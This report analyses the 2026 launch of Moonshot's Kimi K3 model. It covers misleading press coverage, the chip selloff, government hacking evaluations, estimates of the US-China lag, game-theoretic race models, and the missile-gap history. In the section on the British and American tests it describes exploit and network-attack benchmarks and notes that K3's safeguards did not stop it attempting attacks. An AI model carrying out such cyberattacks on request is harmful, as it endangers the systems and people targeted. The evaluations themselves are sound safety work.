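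Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Fedasiuk argued that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China was six to eight months behind the US, and that the gap was now a couple of weeks.

Press coverage left out some of the details. In the Fortune article *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, Gordon (2026) wrote that, according to Moonshot, K3 had performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8 and Sol. Moonshot had used those words only about a test of four tasks in which models speed up small programs that run on AI chips. It had written that K3 was behind Sol overall. Gordon also reported that Arena had ranked K3 the best model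 available, without mentioning that the ranking was for front-end coding.

Reports of K3's price also left out detail. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, against $50 for Fable 5, so "a fraction of the cost" was fair for that comparison. But Artificial Analysis calculated an average cost per task of $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. K3 was therefore only about 10% cheaper than Sol, which ranked above it. It was also about three times as expensive as Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model until then.

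David Sacks, the White House adviser, called the news "concerning" and noted that a Chinese model had taken first place on Arena's front-end coding ranking for the first time. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes how this supported his argument that America needs a hands-off approach to stay ahead. Sacks was right about the ranking, but votes on web pages are weak evidence of which country is winning, and they don't show whether regulation is slowing American companies.

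An opinion piece summarised by OODA Loop, a security news site, disagreed the same day, arguing that K3 was a good model but not at the frontier, and that it probably lacked dangerous hacking abilities.

K3 did surprise people, though, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who Gordon reports had not expected a Chinese model to come this close for another six months. It was a strong model that arrived early, but headline writers presented it as the end of the American lead.

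### The fall in chip shares

Investors had been selling chip shares for weeks before K3 came out. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chipmakers, fell 4.29% on 16 July and closed more than 22% below its June high, according to *美股“AI信仰”遭遇严峻考验* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. So it was already at least 18% below that high the day before. Semafor's *Markets sink on global selloff in chip stocks* (2026) linked the 16 July fall to doubts about AI spending, which record earnings at the chipmaker TSMC had not settled.

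Alphabet's shares fell 4.4% on the same day. Mowshowitz listed the fall among the possible effects of K3, but 金融界 attributed it to a report that Google had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model by months and that the model's coding was disappointing. That report was also about AI capability, but it had nothing to do with Moonshot.

The larger falls came on Friday, when TSMC lost 7%, SoftBank 9% and Zhipu almost 30%. TSMC's fall has a good explanation other than K3. Asia Times reported that the company had forecast a gross margin of 65% to 67% for the next quarter, when the market expected 70%. K3 is a more plausible cause of SoftBank's fall, because investors often treat SoftBank shares as a stand-in for OpenAI, and a cheaper competitor could push down OpenAI's prices.

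Zhipu's fall is the clearest sign that the launch itself moved a share price. Investors were probably reacting to K3's better results, which meant that Zhipu was about to lose its place as the maker of the best open-weight model. Worries about American data centres can't easily explain such a large drop in a Chinese AI developer's shares. K3's price can't easily explain it either, because K3 cost more to use than Zhipu's model. The general selling that week may have made the fall larger.

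Reports disagreed about how much K3 contributed to the wider market fall. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal article which said the launch led investors to sell because they feared that cheaper Chinese models would reduce demand for expensive chips. The chip index lost about 10% that week. But ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026), published on Friday afternoon, did not mention K3 and attributed the falls to profit-taking after a long rise, TSMC's higher spending plans and a possible increase in interest rates.

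K3's launch also gave little reason to fear excess computing capacity. Moonshot recommended running the model on systems with at least 64 AI chips, and within days of the launch it stopped taking new subscribers because its servers could not keep up with demand. K3 was a more obvious threat to the prices that American AI companies could charge. Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026) mentions that threat on 29 July, along with Alphabet's spending and a Chinese memory-chip company's blockbuster share listing.

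The chip index fell 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008, according to Vlastelica (2026), in *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*. But its month-end level, 23% below its record high, was close to where it had closed on the day K3 launched. Nvidia's shares rose over the month, whereas they had fallen 17% in a single day after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. K3 probably made a bad week worse, but there were too many other causes to estimate how much.

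### The British and American hacking tests

On 23 July, a week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3's hacking abilities, based on two tests.

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to being able to run any code on the target. In the second test, The Last Ones, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

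| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken to the highest stage, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The gap on ExploitBench is too large to be luck. K3 didn't reach the highest stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the American models reached it on almost half. If K3 could reach that stage on 7% of such flaws, it would have had only about a 5% chance of failing on all 41. However, all 41 flaws are in one piece of software, so K3 might do better or worse elsewhere.

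K3 completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest models succeeded in six and seven. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would usually be harder to attack. OODA Loop's summary was therefore half right. K3 was well behind the frontier in hacking, but it had some dangerous ability.

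Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, presented the findings as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese models. Shen also noted that the agencies had not named the American models. Without the names, nobody can look up the models' release dates and convert the 44-point gap on ExploitBench into a lag in months.

The agencies were right to call the assessment preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their overall rating of K3's hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' ratings are based on a larger and more varied set of tasks. They updated the page on 12 August but kept "preliminary" in the title.

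Some people thought the tests understated K3. One critic, who uses open-weight models for security research, argued that K3 needs a lot of tokens and had probably reached the 100-million-token limit on the network attack before it had done its best. The critic also argued that the limit was tighter than it looked because it counted text the model had already processed and was only re-reading. The critic would have placed K3 between Opus 4.8 and Sol. UK AISI had acknowledged in its earlier study that it did little to adapt its set-up to open-weight models.

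The objection has some merit for the network attack, since UK AISI had found that other models were still improving at 50 million tokens. A higher limit might well have taken K3 past step 17. But it might have helped the American models too, and K3 would need a very large gain to go from 0 complete exploits on ExploitBench to 20.

For a criminal choosing a model, the gap between K3 and the American models may also have been smaller than the table shows. The agencies switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

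K3 was much better at general coding than at hacking, so its coding score was a poor guide to its hacking ability. The Decoder linked this gap to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of that skill. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that K3 often identifies itself as Claude when users ask. But Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when K3 came out, which left little time to train on its answers. Older Claude models may have contributed more.

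### How far behind K3 was

Estimates of K3's lag ranged from a couple of weeks to eight months.

| Estimate | Based on | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk, as reported by Flanders-China | General judgement | A couple of weeks |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis' index, nearest models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis' index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Interconnects | Launch materials | 3 to 5 months |
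| scaling01 | Epoch's index, nearest models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Epoch's index, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Mowshowitz | Benchmarks and users' reports | At least 4 months, probably about 6 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher | Quality of the initial training only | About 8 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. scaling01 calculated that work with tools and short coding problems, which were K3's strengths, make up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index. Before Epoch tested K3, scaling01 used its Artificial Analysis score to predict a score of about 158 on Epoch's index. After the first real results, scaling01's estimate fell to 155.5. The drop is within the margin of error, but it would be expected if K3 was better at the tasks that Artificial Analysis weights heavily than in general.

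The estimated lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months is also uncertain. It is based on the launch dates of the two models ranked on either side of K3, Fable 5 (37 days earlier) and Opus 4.8 (49 days earlier). But Artificial Analysis also described K3 as comparable to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. If K3 was only level with GPT-5.5, it was about three months behind on the same index.

The newsletter Interconnects estimated that K3 had shortened the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Mowshowitz was more sceptical. He pointed out that K3 seemed clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced more than three months earlier, and was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line on Epoch's index. If so, K3 was a normal step for Chinese developers and not a sudden acceleration. He also thought that K3's benchmark results somewhat overstated its capabilities,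 though he was less certain than usual because few people had managed to use the model by 20 July.

The most reasonable general estimate is four to six months, which agrees with Epoch's index. The shorter estimates rely on an index that suits K3 or on no stated measurement. CAISI estimated eight months for DeepSeek V4 that spring, but it used a different set of tests, so not all of the difference is progress.

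K3 was near the frontier on some tasks, including building web pages, coding and office work, and anyone who bought a model for those tasks could reasonably treat it as a rival to the best American ones. Showing that China had caught up would also require similar results on the hardest mathematics and hacking problems, where K3 was far behind, and a comparison with models that American companies had not released widely. Moonshot's own summary of K3 and Artificial Analysis' ranking of K3 in third place have both held up better than most of the press coverage.

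Later results were just as uneven. TechInformed reported that Moonshot published the weights and a technical report, with a licence that requires some companies selling access to the model to sign a separate agreement. In October a system built on K3 solved none of First Proof's ten problems. That same month Moonshot announced an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. K3.1 Pro's performance on independent tests would have surprised anyone who had dismissed K3 as a product of benchmark training.

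### What Washington did with the news

Brookings noted that the launch had surprised many people in Washington because the gap turned out to be smaller than they had thought. In response, Sacks wanted lighter regulation of American companies, while others in the administration wanted tighter control of Chinese models.

By 20 July, Axios was reporting that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models, in an article Mowshowitz quotes. K3 had revived earlier proposals. The previous year, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to them without a licence. The White House had also considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation had stopped both plans. Another source described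 a milder option, in which the government would publicise possible back doors in Chinese models.

DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported new threats from the administration on 23 July, the day the hacking assessment came out. The assessment weakened the claim that China had caught up, but K3 was still a concern because it had completed a network attack and would soon be free to download. Four months later, the House chairs were still recommending a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, so the general ban that officials had discussed in July had evidently not been imposed.

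## How a misread score can feed a race

A benchmark score can make a race between countries or companies more dangerous only if somebody acts on it. That person starts with an estimate of how close a rival is, revises it when the score comes out, and then decides whether to keep testing a model carefully or hurry.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose an official puts a 20% chance on a rival being within three months of the leading model. The rival then launches a model whose score equals the leader's. If the rival really is that close, the official would expect such a score 90% of the time. But contamination, saturation or a flattering choice of tests could also produce parity when the rival is further behind. If f is the chance of that, Bayes' rule gives

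belief after the score = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × f)

An official who knows that the test is weak might set f at 50% and should raise the estimate from 20% to 31%. An official who trusts the test and sets f at 10% will raise it to 69%. Both have seen the same score, which may accurately record what the model did on the test. The error is in f, which launch posts and leaderboards don't provide.

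Repetition can do similar damage. Suppose the official sets f correctly at 50% but sees the same score three times, in a launch post, a news story and a briefing, and counts each appearance as new evidence. The official's estimate rises to 31% after the first, 45% after the second and 59% after the third.

Whether any of this changes a decision depends on the stakes. Let p be the official's belief, L the loss from being beaten, and C the cost of cutting safety tests, which is mainly the expected harm from faults the tests would have caught. A simple rule is to cut the tests if

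p × L > C

If L is 100 and C is 50, the official should cut the tests when p is above 50%. The official at 31% keeps them and the official at 69% cuts them, so misreading the score changes the decision. Both would cut the tests if C were 10, as they would have before the score came out, and neither would if C were 80. The misreading changes the decision only when C is between 31% and 69% of L.

The rule assumes the best case for skipping the tests, which is that doing so would prevent the whole loss. If skipping them worked only half the time, the expected gain would halve, and even the official at 69% should keep the tests.

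The rival's officials then have to work out why the tests stopped. Suppose they had thought there was a 20% chance that the other country was trying to beat them no matter what, and they think a country doing that is nine times as likely to cut its tests as one that isn't. Their estimate also rises to 69%, and they may cut their own tests in response. The first official sees the rival speeding up and takes it as proof that the score was right. If someone now corrects the score, the original reason for hurrying disappears, but the rival is already hurrying too. The rival may even catch up as a result, making the false belief true.

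### When rivals know each other's strength

Better tests may not solve the problem. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between teams that act rationally on correct information, and found that the information itself can add to the danger.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

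Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. To win, the laggard has to lower its safety to just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, and this gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e, capped at 1. If e is 0.9, a lead (Δ) of 0.45 allows a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. A lead of 0.09 allows a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. So if a faulty benchmark led both teams to believe that a lead of 0.45 was 0.09, the risk would rise from 50% to 90% even though neither team's capabilities had changed.

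Armstrong and colleagues also compared this case with two in which the teams know less. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Spread of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

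Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, and every column gets safer, though at different rates. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If both capabilities are known, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. In the last row, however, moderately hostile teams with similar skills are safer when they know both capabilities than when each knows only its own.

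The model is much simpler than a real race, because in it the strongest team always wins and nobody can negotiate during the race. Complete ignorance is also unrealistic, since a developer learns something about its own AI model by using it. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build enough trust for an agreement.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the team ahead is certain to win. In their model of two states, the chance that state i beats state j is

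exp(mkᵢ) / (exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ))

Here k is a state's capability minus its safety level, and m is a parameter called decisiveness. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and almost always if m is 30. Higher decisiveness usually means more danger, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning.

In this model, public information about capabilities leads states to compete less if it shows they are far apart, and to cut safety to get ahead if it shows they are close. In the example with high enmity that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. They also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness, and not only the winner's, can cause a disaster, because each state then bears the full burden of its own caution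 but shares the benefit.

For AI, the disagreement therefore depends on how much a small lead is worth. If a developer two months ahead could gain a lasting hold over everyone else, m would be high, and an accurate report that two countries were level could be dangerous. If followers can usually catch up, m is lower, and accurate reports should calm the race more often than they intensify it. Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m was low early in the development of the atomic bomb, when estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Scientists were still publishing their results then, and became secretive as success began to look likely. That fits the model, but a world war began at about the same time, and that alone could explain the secrecy.

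The risk depends on how hostile the rivals are as well as how close the race is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model in which a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same model, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. An accurate test might therefore make a very hostile laggard reckless by showing it how far behind it is.

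*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave like this. The experiment paired 338 participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward 1.5 steps and earned the player more immediately, but increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

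The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players took the unsafe option about as often when the risk could reach 90% as when it could reach 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players whose opponent had just chosen the unsafe option had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing it themselves. Players who were behind also chose it more often, but this result was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people take risks in response to an opponent's risk-taking, and weaker evidence that they fear falling behind. It doesn't show how people respond to a misleading score, because the players always knew the true positions. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a disaster in the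 race models hurts everyone.

### The missile gap

The best-documented case of a government overestimating a rival in a technology race is the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both successes were real, but many Americans concluded from them that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States.

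Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and documents, includes the projections that American intelligence agencies approved in February 1960. The table compares the number of Soviet ICBM launchers the agencies expected with the number later analysis found.

| Date | Actual | Air Force projection | Agencies' joint projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
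| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The agencies had watched the Soviet Union test its missile repeatedly and assumed it would be widely deployed. But the missile was cumbersome, and Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few while they developed a better one. The tests were good evidence that the missile worked, but a poor guide to how many there were.

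Several groups stood to gain from a high estimate of Soviet missiles. The Air Force would operate the missiles that America built in response. Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, used the gap to attack President Eisenhower's Republican administration. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass production to hide his country's weakness. His spy on the staff of the American Joint Chiefs had access to the estimates Khrushchev was trying to influence.

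The Army and Navy gave much lower figures. At a 2011 discussion transcribed in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan said other officials didn't take these figures very seriously because neither service would benefit from a bigger missile programme. Their estimate of about 50 launchers for mid-1961 was still far too high, but it was closer than anyone else's, even though they had a motive to give a low number.

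People who relied on the estimates often saw only a simplified version. The historian John Prados told the same audience that Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, refused to discuss the estimate with Senator Stuart Symington. Symington then asked him to divide 36 by 12, roughly the expected Soviet and American missile numbers. Newspapers reported the next day that Dulles had conceded a three-to-one Soviet advantage. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he had not understood during the campaign that the Air Force and the CIA had separate estimates.

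*Of myths and missiles* shows that Dulles briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles in July 1960. But the CIA could not yet prove that the missile gap was false. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the Air Force could argue that the missiles were in any area the planes had not covered.

Satellites changed this. The first successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights together. In 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, also told the CIA that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September the agencies lowered their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, in a document later published as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961). The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. The agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91, so their method worked well once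 they had good evidence.

The same estimate confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. The Soviet threat was therefore real, but it was mainly to Europe, while American voters were worried about an attack on America. Most of the Soviet ability to strike America was in bombers and submarines. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* had already argued during the public row in 1961 that counting ICBMs was a poor way to compare the two sides.

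After the Soviet launches of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. By 1961 it had about 40 ICBMs to the Soviet Union's four, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. But most of the American missiles came after the belief in a Soviet lead was known to be wrong. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, describes Kennedy's fury in February 1961 at a newspaper headline reporting that his own defence study had found no evidence of a gap. Kaplan believes senior officials generally accepted by about March that there was none. Yet in 1967 McNamara, in his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, listed 1,000 land-based Minuteman launchers and 656 missile launchers on submarines.

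The false estimate can't explain all of that. The historian Timothy Naftali says that Kennedy asked McNamara why the country had to buy so many missiles when the Soviets had so few, and that the reason was political, because nobody wanted to risk being behind in four years if the Soviets began a major programme. McNamara said in the 1967 speech that planners had to assume a "worst plausible case", which would justify a large force even with a correct count. Programmes that began partly because of the mistake had also gained supporters by then, so correcting it was not enough to stop them.

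The correction did not calm Khrushchev either. In the autumn of 1961 the American deputy defence secretary said publicly that the United States was ahead. Naftali argues that Khrushchev, who could no longer hide his weakness, tried to frighten the Americans by pressuring them around the world, and that this led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He points out that Kennedy could have used his private channel to Khrushchev instead. This is one historian's reading, and Khrushchev had other reasons to send missiles to Cuba, including protecting its government from invasion. But it is a plausible example of accurate information making a rival more dangerous, partly because of how it was announced.

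### Misperception and spirals

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained how such errors can reinforce each other in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his spiral model, a government builds weapons because it is afraid. It knows it only wants to defend itself, and it assumes its rival knows this too. When the rival builds weapons in response, the government can see no innocent reason for it and concludes that the rival is hostile. It then builds more, and the rival reasons in the same way.

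Jervis also argued that people fit new evidence to what they already believe. One example comes from the missile gap. In the mid-1950s American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 long-range bombers by 1961, partly because Soviet pilots had flown the same planes past foreign observers several times at an air show. CIA economists then worked out that Soviet factories could not be making that many. Analysts who were sure the Soviets wanted to be able to strike first still believed it. According to Kaplan, they decided the factories must be making missiles instead, and kept the number at 500.

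Jervis contrasted the spiral model with a deterrence model, in which the rival really is aggressive and takes restraint for weakness, so reassurance is the wrong response. A military build-up can look the same in both cases, but the best responses are opposite. To choose the right one, a government needs evidence of what its rival intends, and a count of missiles or a benchmark score provides very little.

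The same problem could arise in AI. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. For example, an American company might hold back a strong model for months to test its safety. Chinese officials who heard about the model but not the tests could easily suspect that the company was building a secret lead.

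The comparison with the missile gap has limits. The agencies' estimate for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, while disputes about Chinese AI are mostly over whether the lag is nearer two months or eight. A government that worries about Chinese developers may be exaggerating, but they really have been close behind.

The evidence also differs. The Soviet Union hid its missiles, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model and test it within days. Unreleased models are much more like the hidden missiles. But a model's capability is harder to establish than the number of launchers, which photographs could settle, because no single observation is enough. An AI developer that is behind can also train on the answers of the leader's model, so a lead may be harder to keep than it was in missiles.

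Surplus missiles cost money and frightened the other side, but an AI developer that skips safety tests because of a false alarm may release a faulty model, which can do damage even if no rival ever responds.

### The dispute over race rhetoric

People who think talk of an AI race is harmful usually point first to its effect on behaviour. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that both the rhetoric and a real race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. They also recognised that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including competition for scarce researchers and China's stated aim of leading the world in AI.

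Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, has since become more critical. His article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* argues that China's AI strategy puts long-term development first, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. In his view, the American story of a race with China is mostly about American companies, and it is dangerous because it could provoke the race it describes. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, also challenges the idea that the two countries are in a contest only one can win.

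The story became influential in Washington after the release of ChatGPT. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, policymakers there took up the ideas that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would dominate for good. Together, these ideas imply that the United States must do everything it can to reach AGI before China. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that this seemingly simple argument depends on several premises. The first is that AI could give one superpower a decisive advantage over the other, which benchmarks can't test.

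The case that the competition is real doesn't depend on all three ideas. American companies are plainly competing with one another, and Ó hÉigeartaigh agrees that they are racing to AGI. Chinese developers have released models within months of the best American ones, and some of these can help people break into computer systems, whatever their makers' long-term goals are. A government's goals can also change faster than its rival can prepare. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which criticizes racing, cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. If the United States and China both slowed down, a less careful developer might continue.

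Much of the disagreement is about what each side would prefer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose each side values restraint by both at 4, racing alone at 5, a race by both at 2, and holding back alone at 0. Racing is then always the better choice, so neither a country's belief about its rival nor an error in a benchmark affects whether it races.

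If AI is dangerous enough to lower the value of racing alone from 5 to 3, each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back too. If a side thinks its rival will race with probability q, holding back is worth 4(1 − q) and racing is worth 3(1 − q) + 2q, so racing is better only if q is above one third. The outcome then depends on what each side believes about the other, which makes false alarms dangerous and reassurance valuable.

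Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the AI race. They argue that racing adds to the risks, may bring smaller benefits than people think, and makes the rival more likely to race. Their argument is persuasive if a disaster would hurt both countries and each can tell whether the other is holding back. It is weaker if one side considers the risk small, because racing alone then looks attractive to that side.

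A benchmark score is poor evidence of q in any case. A Chinese company that wants to sell a cheap, capable model and another trying to reach AGI first could launch models with identical scores. Spending on large training runs, control over chips and the treatment of safety tests would be better evidence of which company was racing.

### When the lead looks too large

A score can also make a rival look weaker than it is, such as when the test set-up doesn't suit the rival's model. Suppose again that an official puts a 20% chance on a rival being close, but this time the rival's model scores well below the leader's. If the official thinks a close rival would score this badly 10% of the time and a distant one 90% of the time, the estimate falls to 2.7%. But if the unsuitable set-up meant that a close rival would score this badly 60% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 14%. If a precaution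 such as patching hospital software early is worth taking once the chance of a close rival reaches 5%, an official who relied on the 2.7% estimate would wrongly decide against it.

Overconfidence has different effects from alarm in the race models. If the leader in the earlier example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a true lead of 0.45, wrongly believes that its lead is 0.9, it chooses full safety. A laggard that knows the truth can then overtake it with a safety level just under 0.55, so the chance of disaster is about 45%, slightly lower than the 50% when both teams are well informed. The leader suffers most, because it loses a race it could have won. Whether everyone else is worse off depends on who the laggard is and what it would do with the technology, which the model leaves out.

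Sputnik is the usual example of complacency. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the United States underestimated Soviet progress and that Eisenhower gave his own satellite programme a low priority until the launch surprised policymakers. But Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, show that the CIA had warned Eisenhower of Soviet plans to go into space. The public was far more alarmed than he was because it hadn't heard the warnings and knew little of America's own programmes. So Eisenhower may have given the programme a low priority less because he underestimated the Soviets than because he thought being first into orbit didn't matter much. That judgement was wrong about the political effect, and the public's alarm helped to create the belief in a missile gap, which overestimated Soviet strength.

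A fair objection to playing down a rival's results to keep the peace is that officials may then overestimate their own country's lead. If they spend a year hearing that Chinese models are far behind, and one then matches the best American model on a famous test, they will probably believe the next alarming claim too easily. This may explain some of Washington's shock at Kimi K3 in July 2026.

### Evidence of an actual decision

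Very little direct evidence connects a benchmark score to a particular decision to cut safety work or take hostile measures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that when a company announces a breakthrough, its competitors often cut short their planned safety evaluations. That is plausible, but the paper gives no example of anyone doing this because of a score. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that direct evidence on whether competition makes developers less careful is still limited, which is why they ran their experiment.

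A misread score could feed a race through a company's safety policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Under a rule like this, misjudging a competitor's model could lead directly to weaker safeguards.

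The government cases are harder to interpret. After Kimi K3's launch, American officials revived earlier proposals, so the score may have affected when they acted more than what they proposed. The missile gap is far better documented, through declassified estimates and a president's secret recordings, yet historians still can't say how many of the 1,000 missiles the United States would have built without the belief in a gap.

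To show that a score caused an escalation, a researcher would need a dated record of the tests a developer had planned, the rival's result and the decision to drop the tests. The researcher would also need some reason to think the developer would otherwise have run them. No such record appears to be public. This is only weak evidence that such decisions are rare, because a company that skipped tests to keep up with a rival would have little reason to disclose it.

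## What an evaluation report should state

Most rules for reporting AI test results are voluntary. The few binding ones cover catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, but not the comparisons between companies and countries that investors and officials use. A developer can publish a score, or an agency can publish an estimate of how many months some models lag behind others, without having to say which conclusions the number can't support.

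### Existing rules and proposals

| Rules | What a report should contain | Who must comply | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Purpose of the test, how the tester ran it, uncertainty, suitably limited claims | Nobody | Draft; comments closed in March |
| STREAM | What a dangerous-capability test measures, how the developer ran it, how the results informed decisions | Nobody | Published in August 2025 |
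| Oxford-led checklist | Definition of the ability, contamination, statistics, analysis of errors, case for validity | Nobody | Published in 2025 |
| Ganhotra's audit trail | Findings of manual reviews, hidden requirements, leak checks, a second score on cleaner items | Nobody | Proposal |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Evidence that tests of risky models are valid and reproducible | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | In force |
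| California's frontier AI law | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | The largest developers | In force since January 2026 |

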